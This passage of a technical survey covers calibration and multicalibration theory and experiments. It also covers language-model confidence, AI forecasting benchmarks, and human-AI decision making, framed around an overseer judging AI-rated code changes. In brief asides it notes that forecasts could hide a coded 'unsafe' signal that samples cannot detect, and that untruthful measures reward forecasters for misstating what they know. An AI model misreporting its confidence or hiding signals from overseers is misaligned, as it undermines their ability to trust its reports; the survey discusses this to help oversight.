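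Dagan and colleagues found a labeling strategy that achieves this for some ε above zero. It divides the row into two halves and applies the same strategy within each. When the pointer chooses a cell in the right half, the labeler can erase every minus in the left half. When the pointer chooses a cell in the left half, the labeler can erase every plus in the right half. A pointer that keeps switching therefore loses both kinds of sign. A pointer that fills much of the left half and then stays in the right half loses only minus signs. The labeler responds by writing more minus signs in the right half, which reduces the number of plus signs without making the total number of minus signs too large.

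They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, which holds even when the adversary ignores the forecasts.

Their proof of the upper bound uses the minimax theorem, so it doesn't provide an efficient method. Zhang provided one in July 2026 by replacing the unknown chance of the next event with an estimate and adding a correction similar to Foster's method. It takes on the order of T^(7/2) log T steps, which counts as efficient in theory but is roughly 10²² steps for a million forecasts. In October, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, using a simpler labeling strategy and fewer simultaneous games.

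For a million forecasts, ignoring constants, the bounds are:

| Bound | Type | Cumulative error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^0.5 | Lower | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| T^0.528 | Lower | 1,470 | 0.0015 |
| T^0.54389 | Lower | 1,830 | 0.0018 |
| T^0.662942288 | Upper | 9,500 | 0.0095 |
| T^(2/3) | Upper | 10,000 | 0.0100 |

Reaching an ECE of 0.01 therefore takes between 24,000 and 860,000 forecasts in the worst case. The new upper bound improves on the old one by only 5% at this length. It matters mainly because it shows that T^(2/3) is not the true limit.

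Forecasting many outcomes at once takes far longer. For d yes-or-no outcomes, methods that use a grid of possible forecasts need about (1/ε)^d rounds to reach an error of ε. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduce this to d raised to a power of order 1/ε. After each round, their simple method stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weights of 1 for the latest, 1/3 for the one before, then 1/5 and so on. It then picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights, as the next forecast. For 1,000 outcomes and an error of 0.1, this takes about 10³⁰ rounds instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, ignoring constants, which is still far too many to be practical.

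### Smoother measures of calibration

ECE treats 50% and 50.0001% as unrelated forecasts. Suppose half of 1,000 changes are safe and a forecaster says 50% every time. ECE is then 0. If we add a different tiny amount to each forecast, every change gets its own level set. The frequency of safe changes in each level set is now either 0 or 1, which is about 0.5 away from the forecast, so ECE jumps to about 0.5.

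The smooth calibration error avoids this by giving similar forecasts similar weights. It is the largest possible average of

w(p) × (y − p),

where the weight w(p) lies between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than the forecast does. If the weights could vary freely from one forecast value to the next, the result would be ECE. The calibration distance is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, both measures stay close to 0, since moving every forecast back to 50% restores calibration.

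These measures are also easier to keep low. Dawid's adversary, who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below one half, forces a large ECE on any deterministic forecaster. But if the forecaster alternates between 49% and 51%, the calibration distance is 0.01, because exactly half of the events happen and a constant forecast of 50% would have been perfectly calibrated. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a deterministic method from 2025 that keeps the cumulative calibration distance at or below 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T events.

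Ji and Gu proved that no method can improve on the √T rate. Coin tosses can't prove this, because a forecaster can offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts that add almost no new error. Their adversary makes such forecasts add substantial error. Let S be the running total of y − p, and let r = √T/3.

1. While S is between −r and r, the adversary makes the event happen with probability q = 1/2 + S/(4r). With a million forecasts, r is about 333, so if S is 100 the probability is 57.5%.
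2. Once S reaches r or −r, the adversary repeats one outcome forever: the event always happens if S is positive, and never happens if S is negative. S can then never move back toward zero.

If the forecaster lets S reach the limit, the smooth calibration error is at least r, because a constant weight of 1 or −1 picks up the whole total. To prevent this, the forecaster has to push S back toward zero. If S is positive, for example, it must announce a p above q. But the weight 1/2 − p detects this. Let A be the running total of (1/2 − p)(y − p). In each round of the first phase, the average increases are

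- S²: q(1 − q) + (q − p)² + 2S(q − p)
- A: (q − p)² − S(q − p)/(4r).

The last terms have opposite signs, so whatever the forecaster does to keep S down increases A. Dividing the first line by 8r and adding it to the second cancels these terms. The sum rises by at least q(1 − q)/(8r) per round, and q(1 − q) is at least 3/16 because q stays between 25% and 75%. Over T rounds this adds up to order T/r, or √T. The full proof gives an expected cumulative smooth calibration error of at least 9√T/155.

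For a million forecasts, the best achievable total calibration distance is therefore between about 29 and 2,001, or at most about 0.002 per forecast. The lower bound also holds if the adversary knows the forecaster's method but must fix all the outcomes in advance.

### A useful measure that no sample can estimate

An overseer who best-responds to the exact forecasts can have high swap regret even when the smooth calibration error is low. Suppose the overseer earns 1 point for correctly guessing whether a change is safe. If the forecasts alternate between 49% and 51% and Dawid's adversary chooses the outcomes, the overseer is wrong every time. The overseer would be right every time if they swapped their two guesses, so their average swap regret is 1, but the smooth calibration error is about 0.005.

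Calibration decision loss, the largest swap regret of any user with payoffs between 0 and 1, does catch this failure. But *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* proves that no measure can both limit swap regret for exact best responses and be reliable on a sample:

1. Take a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample of any size, no two forecasts are exactly the same.
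2. Consider a user who names a probability and is penalized by its squared error. The best response is to repeat the forecast.
3. Within the sample, a swap can replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it, 0 or 1. This removes the whole squared error, which is at least 1/9 on every case.
4. A measure that limits swap regret on every set of cases must therefore be at least 1/9 on the sample, however large the sample is.
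5. A measure that is reliable on samples must approach 0 here, because the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. No measure can do both.

If no forecast repeats, the sample can't show whether a forecast of 50.00123% really means a chance of about 50% or whether its last digits are a code for "unsafe". Choosing a better formula alone doesn't solve this problem.

### Rounding before acting

The paper's solution is for the overseer to round each forecast before choosing an action. Many cases then share the same rounded value, so the overseer can measure how often the event happens among them. In the example with 49% and 51%, rounding to the nearest 10% turns both forecasts into 50%, and the swap regret disappears.

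The simplest measure of this kind is the ECE of the rounded forecasts. With T cases, the best number of bins is about T^(1/3), which gives an error of order T^(−1/3). The paper's new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), brings the error close to order T^(−1/2). It rounds each forecast randomly up or down to a multiple of 1/m, keeping the average unchanged, and then approximates the calibration decision loss of the rounded forecasts, ignoring biases of up to 1/m. The value of m balances this loss against the rounding error. SCDL can use more bins than ECE because only some of the errors can affect any one decision.

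If a model's SCDL is 0.05, the overseer should round forecasts to multiples of 1/32. A forecast of 86% becomes 87.5% with probability 0.52 and about 84.4% otherwise, so the overseer approves the change about half the time and holds it for review the rest. The theorem limits swap regret to 2 × 0.05 + 2/32, or about 0.16 of the payoff range. In the running example that is 8 points per change, too weak a limit to be much use. With an SCDL of 0.01, the limit is about 1.8 points.

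The table below compares the main options. Its last column shows how quickly a perfectly calibrated forecaster's measured error falls toward zero as the sample grows.

| Measure | Limits swap regret? | Error on a sample of T cases |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Yes, for exact best responses | Does not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | No | T^(−1/2) |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Yes, with an adjusted response | T^(−1/4) |
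| Cutoff calibration error | Only for swaps that preserve order | T^(−1/2) |
| ECE after rounding | Yes, if the overseer rounds too | T^(−1/3) |
| SCDL | Yes, if the overseer rounds too | T^(−1/2) log T |

No measure that limits every user's swap regret can have a better rate than T^(−1/2), so SCDL is optimal except for the logarithm. Because of the logarithm, SCDL's rate is better than that of rounded ECE only above about 25 million cases, ignoring other constants. The cutoff calibration error is the largest total error over any range of forecasts, divided by the number of cases. It may suit an overseer with few actions, because it limits swap regret for all swaps up to a factor proportional to the number of actions. The running example has only three actions.

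The paper also tested the measures on simulated data, training a simple model on 500 cases and estimating its calibration from 1,000. SCDL varied least between samples in three of the four settings. In the first, its standard deviation was 0.003, compared with 0.011 for binned ECE. However, SCDL values also tend to be smaller, and in the second setting SCDL varied more than binned ECE relative to its average value (17% compared with 13%).

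A further experiment compared the measures with one user's swap regret in 200 simulated settings. Every measure except smooth calibration error tracked swap regret well. With the forecasts reversed, so that high forecasts meant low chances, the cutoff error no longer tracked swap regret, while ECE still tracked it closely and SCDL moderately well.

### Sample sizes for multicalibration

In the batch setting, calibration alone takes about 1/e² cases for an ECE of e, which is enough to estimate the overall frequency. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that multicalibration takes about 1/e³ cases, up to logarithmic factors. The 2018 algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure, required about 1/e⁷ cases.

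The extra factor of 1/e comes from the number of tests. Collina and colleagues show that about log(N)/e² cases are enough to pass any fixed list of N tests. But limiting the ECE within each group requires a test for every possible way of labeling each forecast value "too high" or "too low". With 1/e forecast values, there are 2^(1/e) such labelings, a number whose logarithm is proportional to 1/e.

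The lower bound uses about 1/e kinds of cases, each with a slightly different chance of the event. The groups prevent a forecaster from pooling the kinds, so it must learn each chance to within about e. This takes about 1/e² cases for each kind, or 1/e³ in total.

With a fixed number of groups, the number of cases needed eventually scales as 1/e² again, because the forecaster can estimate a separate frequency for every combination of groups. But g groups can form 2^g combinations, so for e = 0.01 this approach needs fewer than 1/e³ cases only if there are six or fewer groups.

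More detailed forecasts need much more data. With k possible outcomes, the requirement is about 1/e^(k+1). *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts of several related quantities, such as the mean and variance of the downtime a change will cause. The variance cannot always be multicalibrated by itself. Suppose one kind of change always causes one hour of downtime and another always causes two. The variance is 0 within each kind but 0.25 when equal numbers of both are pooled, so no variance forecast is right both for each kind and for the pool. Forecasting the mean as well separates the two kinds. With k such quantities, for k of at least 2, the requirement is about 1/e^(k+2).

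Ignoring constants, and the logarithmic factors in the multicalibration rates, the sample sizes are:

| Goal | e = 0.05 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | 400 | 10,000 |
| A fixed list of 1,000 tests | 2,800 | 69,000 |
| A fixed list of 63 million tests | 7,200 | 180,000 |
| Multicalibration, two outcomes | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, three outcomes | 160,000 | 100 million |
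| Multicalibration of mean, variance and skewness | 3.2 million | 10 billion |

An overseer who knows their own payoffs can therefore save a lot of data by choosing the tests in advance. With 1,000 tests, they can check the average forecast for each of three actions in 333 groups. The same number of cases, held out from training, is also roughly enough to check whether an existing model passes.

The tolerance e applies to errors weighted by how common the cases are. To keep the bias below 5 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of all changes, e must be 0.005. The 1,000 tests then need about 280,000 cases, and multicalibration needs about 8 million.

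When outcomes are hard to determine, samples are small and even simple checks are imprecise. If engineers examine 200 randomly chosen changes, their estimate of the share that is safe has a 95% margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. If the sample divides evenly among three actions, the margin for each action is up to 12 points.

### Measures that reward honest forecasts

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the real probabilities cannot expect a better result by announcing something else. ECE is not truthful, as the forecaster who always says 50.5% shows. Smooth calibration error is not truthful either. On a million fair coin tosses, honest forecasts of 50% have an average cumulative error of about 400, while slightly biased forecasts can keep the error to a power of log T, where T is the number of tosses.

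The Brier score rewards honesty, but it measures refinement as well as calibration. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, develops calibration errors that are perfectly truthful, including some that sort forecasts into only two bins. Truthfulness matters most when the overseer uses the measure to train, select or pay forecasters, because they then have a reason to hide what they know if doing so improves their measured calibration.

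## 2023 to 2026: experiments on real models

The sample sizes needed to guarantee multicalibration are calculated for the worst case, and a trained model may need much less correction, or none. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* by running multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models.

The models predicted yes-or-no outcomes from five tables of data, such as whether a borrower would default. For each table, Hansen and colleagues defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as married people over 60, and measured a smoothed version of ECE in the group where it was highest. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of correction, isotonic regression and multicalibration. Isotonic regression ignores the groups and replaces forecasts with observed frequencies, without reversing the order of any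 two forecasts. For multicalibration, they tested the 2018 algorithm, which corrects one group at a time, and a family of algorithms from 2023 based on a game between two learners.

On a medical dataset of about 10,000 people, the worst group's error was as follows:

| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | 2018 algorithm | 2023 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
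| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Neither kind of correction clearly improved the first three models, since the neural network's gain from the 2023 algorithms is within the noise. The other three were poorly calibrated before correction, and the 2018 algorithm helped them a lot. The 2018 algorithm's results are identical for all six models, probably because it did best when it received all the training data and the original model received none. With that split, its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the neural network.

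The main drawback of multicalibration algorithms is that they need data the model has not already fitted. On mortgage data, they reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the better models. The neural network's worst group had the lowest error when the algorithm got 40% of the training data. Accuracy was highest when the algorithm got only 10%, about 2 percentage points above its level at 40%. Reusing the training data sometimes worked, but on credit data it often raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1.

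The algorithms were more useful for larger models trained on images and text. The 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. But for a language model that detects toxic comments, the algorithm reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression reached 0.032 without using the groups.

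### Why ordinary training can be enough

If a test's correlation with a model's errors is β, correcting the predictions for it lowers the Brier score by at least β², as in the proof about swap agnostic learning. A model that already has nearly the lowest possible score therefore cannot have errors that correlate strongly with such a test.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) applies this argument to networks of different sizes. A larger network can contain a copy of a smaller one, compute the test, and add the correction. If the best larger network lowers the score by less than β², the smaller one has no violation as large as β that such a test could detect. For β = 0.05, a violation that large would allow an improvement of at least 0.0025, and the best network's score is at most 0.25. So if training always finds the best network of each size as the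 network grows, at most 100 sizes can have a violation that large.

Real training doesn't find the best network. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, also point out that the theorem doesn't specify which tests a network of a given size will pass. The theorem still helps explain the table. Neural networks and logistic regression minimize a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Support vector machines don't minimize a proper loss. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each outcome, so it can count the same evidence several times and become overconfident.

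### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGrad* describes a method that trains boosted decision trees on the features and the model's own forecast. Boosting builds many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Because the trees can split on the forecast as well as the features, they can single out cases like "security changes rated near 70%". The method repeats this with the corrected forecasts and stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

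Meta tested the method in live experiments on 27 models whose existing versions used Platt scaling, which converts scores to probabilities with a single S-shaped curve. The method did significantly better on 24. On a second platform with 120 models, it reduced ECE for 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%. The median reduction in log loss, a proper loss that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was only 1.4%. ECE rose by at least 7.6% in a tenth of the models. Meta's engineers examined a sample of the models with the worst results and mostly found mistakes in the setup of the training and test data.

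*MCGrad* presents these results as evidence against Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often good enough. On 11 public datasets, the new method reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the 2018 algorithm. However, the starting model was always logistic regression, which misses many patterns that boosted trees can find, so part of the gain probably came from a better model. The reduction also depended on dataset size. It was 93% on a dataset with 3.2 million people, but only 4% on the credit data and 3% on the medical data, both of which Hansen and colleagues had also used. The live experiments are stronger evidence because those 27 models were already boosted trees.

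### Is explicit multicalibration worth the data?

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon ask whether holding back training data for multicalibration is worthwhile if ordinary training does nearly as well. They prove that methods like Meta's can achieve multicalibration if each correction can apply to a chosen group and a chosen range of forecasts. Such methods need to round the forecasts only once, at the end, whereas standard algorithms round them at every step. But this doesn't necessarily reduce the data needed, because richer corrections are harder to learn. Their analysis also weakens the contrast with ordinary training, since Meta's method itself minimizes a proper loss.

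In a 2024 blog post, computer scientist Jessica Hullman noted that multicalibration had far fewer empirical results than other methods for expressing uncertainty and seemed to need a lot of data. Some medical researchers she discusses consider calibration for every combination of patient characteristics utopian and think ordinary calibration is enough. Others agree that the data requirements are too high but would still test for groups whose predictions are poorly calibrated.

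An overseer usually doesn't control how the vendor trains the model, so testing is a good compromise. If the worst group's error is low on held-out cases, there is little to fix. Otherwise, Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first, because it is fast and has no settings to tune. Both multicalibration algorithms in their study were very sensitive to their settings, and finding good settings could take hours.

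The overseer should run the test on the cases that reach them. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) examines an advertising system that narrows down its candidates in stages, and finds that calibration deteriorates by the time the system makes its decision. The same could happen with code changes. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 changes a 90% chance of being safe, and 900 of them are. An automatic filter approves the 500 simplest, of which 490 are safe. Of the 500 that reach the overseer, only 410 (82%) are safe, so the best response is to review them instead of approving them. Treating "reaches the overseer" as one of the groups would prevent this, but good training on all the changes doesn't.

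### Getting a probability from a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. There are three common ways to get a probability from it:

- **Token probabilities.** The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so we can read off the probability of "yes", or of "true" when we ask whether its previous answer was correct.
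- **Agreement among samples.** We ask the same question 20 times. If 14 of the answers agree, the confidence is 70%.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes "I am 70% sure" as part of its answer.

These can differ a lot. A model that makes the same mistake every time has perfect agreement among its samples, for example.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token by minimizing log loss on a huge amount of text. Since log loss is a proper loss and the models are very flexible, theory gives some reason to expect good calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that pretrained models generally have well-calibrated token probabilities, and that post-training makes their calibration worse. Post-training turns the model into a useful assistant, often by rewarding responses that people prefer. One problem is that the reward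 models standing in for human raters often favor confident responses, correct or not. Stated confidence also tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express uncertainty.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers bases the reward only on whether the answer is right, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. The usual remedy is to add a proper scoring rule to the reward.

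Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses (p − y)², where p is its stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is correct. If the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² = q² − (p − q)².

This is highest when p = q and increases with q, so the model should give its best answer and state its confidence honestly. RLCR, a method that *CALIBER* (2026) uses for comparison, combines a correctness reward with a calibration reward in this way.

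Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but using it here instead of the squared error can favor wrong answers. A model with a 50% chance of being right that states 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The choice of scoring rule also affects what the model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared versions of one model trained with different proper scoring rules and found that similar improvements in Brier score could have different causes. The version trained on the Brier score gained most from using more information about the outcomes. A version whose rule gave more weight to some ranges of probability gained most from reducing systematic bias, which an overseer with enough records could have corrected afterwards.

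When a model reasons at length before answering, its confidence is more reliable at some points than at others. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that after reinforcement learning, confidence becomes informative only once the model has committed to an approach. In on-policy distillation, another kind of post-training, a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on its own outputs. The paper finds that after this training, confidence is useful early in the reasoning, but later it can be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For reinforcement-trained models, combining answers using confidence from only the reliable parts of the reasoning was 6.1 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote.

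An overseer might want a forecast before a model starts work. *CALIBER* shows that training a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning can make the early estimates collapse to a few values, which reduces their refinement. Training the early estimates first avoids this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that previous training methods calibrated confidence in single answers, and that none predicted whether an AI agent would eventually complete a long task.

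### Forecasting real events

Questions about events that happen after a model's training data ends are a good test, because the answers cannot be in that data. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them search tools or market prices. On the roughly 1,500 questions resolved since the end of June 2025, a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency had a Brier score of about 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the smaller of two older Qwen models scored 0.234, which is worse than the constant forecast.

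Three of the Claude models had training data that extended past June 2025, so they may have seen some of the answers. That doesn't seem to have helped much, since the fourth Claude model, Opus 4.1, had the best score. All six models were at least about a year old by December 2026.

The overall scores hide how the models differ by topic. Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.6 had similar scores on 115 weather questions, 0.123 and 0.129, but scored 0.102 and 0.229 on 34 geopolitics questions. With so few geopolitics questions, a few confident mistakes could account for much of the gap. A bad score may also mean only that a topic is hard to predict, so detecting miscalibration would require a multicalibration test with topics as the groups.

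*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares the calibration of language models with that of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Superforecasters typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 to 0.05. The paper concludes that the models trail superforecasters more in calibration than in forecasting ability, although the superforecasters had answered different questions.

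### AI systems against expert forecasters

Specialized systems that search for news and combine several models do much better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms.

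Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in a single round in 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

Another difficulty is that the benchmark shows forecasters a market price for each question from a prediction platform. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting this price unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August on the benchmark's scale, where higher is better. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying. The benchmark's own baseline models had a median score of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, just above the 50 points for always answering 50%. A system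 that copies a good price matches its calibration and refinement without adding any information, and someone overseeing code changes would have no such price to give it.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which humans and AI systems answer the same questions during the same period, and the AI systems cannot see the humans' forecasts. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems. A score below 0 means that the humans did better. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer. Neither 2026 difference is statistically significant. In the summer, four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system.

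These results are good evidence that the best AI systems now roughly match expert humans in overall accuracy on such questions, but much weaker evidence about calibration. If every forecast is 10 percentage points too high, the calibration score is only 0.01, and slightly better refinement can make up for it. The overall score can then match an expert's, even though only 80% of the changes rated 90% likely to be safe are actually safe. An overseer who relies on those ratings would approve more unsafe changes than expected.

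The tournaments are too small to settle this. The spring comparison between the AI team and the professionals used 99 questions, of which 63 had yes-or-no answers. Dividing those 63 among ten forecast values leaves about six per value, so the observed frequency for each value could easily be off by 20 percentage points through chance alone. Some AI systems on ForecastBench have answered about 3,000 market questions with known outcomes, enough for a useful check of their own calibration, but the superforecasters have answered only 57.

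The questions also cover a limited range. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and argues that researchers should find out how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast might estimate how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

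## 2023 to 2026: when the overseer knows things the model does not

Suppose an AI rates 200 code changes 90% likely to be safe, and 180 of them are. The overseer knows, but the AI cannot see, that a team rushing to meet a deadline wrote 50 of the 200. Only 32 of those 50 are safe, compared with 148 of the other 150. With the usual payoffs, approving all 200 earns 1,000 points, while approving only the other 150 earns 1,400. Holding a change for review gains 4 points if it is safe and loses 6 if it is unsafe, so holding the 50 rushed changes adds 32 × 4 − 18 × 6 = 20 points to that, for a total of 1,420.

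The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and no rule that uses only the forecast could beat approving everything. The theorem that limits the overseer's loss to twice the ECE still holds, but it does not cover rules that also use the deadline. The 2026 tutorial by Collina and colleagues presents this as the theorem's limitation.

Jessica Hullman argued in a November 2024 blog post that it is nearly a tautology to say calibration is enough for good decisions. The claim assumes that the decision maker has only the forecast, and such a person can do no better than trust it. But hospitals and companies often keep a human expert, rather than automate the decision, precisely because they expect the expert to have information that the forecast leaves out.

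### Why better calibrated confidence may not help

In experiments, people who saw better calibrated confidence scores did not reliably make better decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of these user studies. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was too high or too low. Cao and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people, but that calibrating the scores made no difference.

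*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offered an explanation. A sensible person trusts an AI's prediction more when the AI is more confident. If the person also has information the AI lacks, trusting it this way can keep them from making the best decisions, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated.

The game studio from earlier gains 10 points for each safe change it approves and loses 10 for each unsafe one, so it should approve changes that are more than 50% likely to be safe. Its overseer forms a view of each change before seeing the AI's forecast. The table shows how many changes prove safe.

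| Overseer's own view | AI says 60% | AI says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 58 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Confident | 62 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

The AI is calibrated, since 120 of the 200 changes it rates at 60% are safe, as are 140 of the 200 it rates at 70%. The overseer's view is also informative. But the best policy is to reject only the doubtful changes that the AI rates at 70%, which earns 1,300 points. To discover this policy, the overseer would have to approve doubtful changes when the AI is less confident and reject them when it is more confident. A policy earns at most 1,200 points if higher AI confidence never changes an approval to a rejection.

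Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this. Some arise even when the AI announces the exact probability given everything it can observe.

Their remedy is to calibrate the AI's forecasts separately for each level of the overseer's confidence. In the example, the AI would forecast 58% or 45% for doubtful changes and 62% or 95% for the others. The overseer could then approve everything above 50% and earn 1,300 points. This is multicalibration with the overseer's confidence levels as the groups. The groups don't overlap, so ordinary recalibration within each one is enough. Calibrating this way also repairs the theorem about decisions, because the comparison now includes every rule that uses both the forecast and the overseer's stated confidence. However, the AI must know the overseer's view before it gives a forecast, and such systems don't usually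 work that way.

The underlying property is *human alignment*, which means that the event should not become less likely when both the AI and the person become more confident. If the worst violation is α, some sensible policy comes close to the best one, and for the studio's payoffs it falls short by at most 25α points per change. Before the correction, α is 0.13 (the drop from 58% to 45%), so the limit is 3.25 points per change, while the actual loss is 0.25.

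### Evidence from people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked their theory on existing data from four tasks: dating a painting, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, recognizing a US city from a photograph, and guessing from demographic facts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. They used 15,063 predictions by 471 participants. The last three columns give the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen positive case received a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one.

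| Task | Worst alignment violation | ECE | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.058 | 0.084 | 86.7 | 72.7 | 82.0 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.085 | 89.9 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.066 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
| Income | 0.298 | 0.109 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 79.9 |

The AI's advice helped people in every task, but people with AI beat the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best, and by only 0.3 points. This comparison across tasks is weak evidence that alignment itself matters, because the tasks differ in many ways and the AI was also best calibrated on cities. Participants also raised their confidence more when the AI's confidence was higher, whatever they had thought before, as the theory assumes.

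*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that controlled alignment directly, using a card game with 703 recruited players. A computer picks a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player sees 21 of the cards, guesses the color of the picked card, sees the AI's probability that it is red, and may then change the guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the game biased which cards the players saw. In the worst-aligned group, players saw too few red cards exactly when the AI's probability of red was too low, so their own impressions misled them.

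Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. A fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group, but the AI's confidence was multicalibrated to players' confidence. Multicalibration reduced the worst violation from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. This comparison is a better test of multicalibration because both groups saw cards with the same bias, whereas the 15-point difference is between groups that saw differently biased cards. The experimenters expect a larger effect from finer confidence levels or more calibration data.

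Alignment may also make it faster to learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyzes a learner's regret, meaning how far its total payoff falls short of the best policy that uses both the overseer's confidence and the AI's. Suppose the overseer has 3 levels of confidence and the AI uses 100 values. In general, the overseer has to learn each of the 300 combinations separately. With perfect alignment, they need only one threshold on the AI's confidence for each of their 3 levels. Over 10,000 decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants, total regret is about 1,700 in general and 530 with perfect alignment. In data from two human studies, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even where alignment was imperfect. The analysis requires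 the overseer to learn the outcome every time, whatever they decided.

### Finding the cases where people add something

A model can be more accurate than a person on average even when the person knows something useful about particular cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses multicalibration to find those cases. It groups cases so that, within each group, no model in a chosen class can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If a person's predictions correlate with the outcomes inside such a group, the person must be using information, or a way of reasoning, that the models lack.

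The method then fits a simple regression of outcomes on the person's predictions, separately in each group. The regression's squared error is lower than that of every model in the class by at least 4 times the squared covariance between prediction and outcome, up to a small tolerance. For example, suppose half the changes in a group are safe and no model can do better than predicting 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25. An engineer calls each change safe or unsafe and is right 80% of the time. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the score falls by 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, to 0.16. Where the engineer's calls are uninformative, the regression gives them no weight.

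Alur and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays of patients who might have a collapsed lung. Physicians did not outperform the algorithms on average, but for nearly 30% of patients their judgment improved on the algorithms' predictions. The method can identify those patients in advance. It can also help an overseer decide whether to automate a task, but it requires past cases that record both the outcome and the expert's prediction.

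### Combining and delegating

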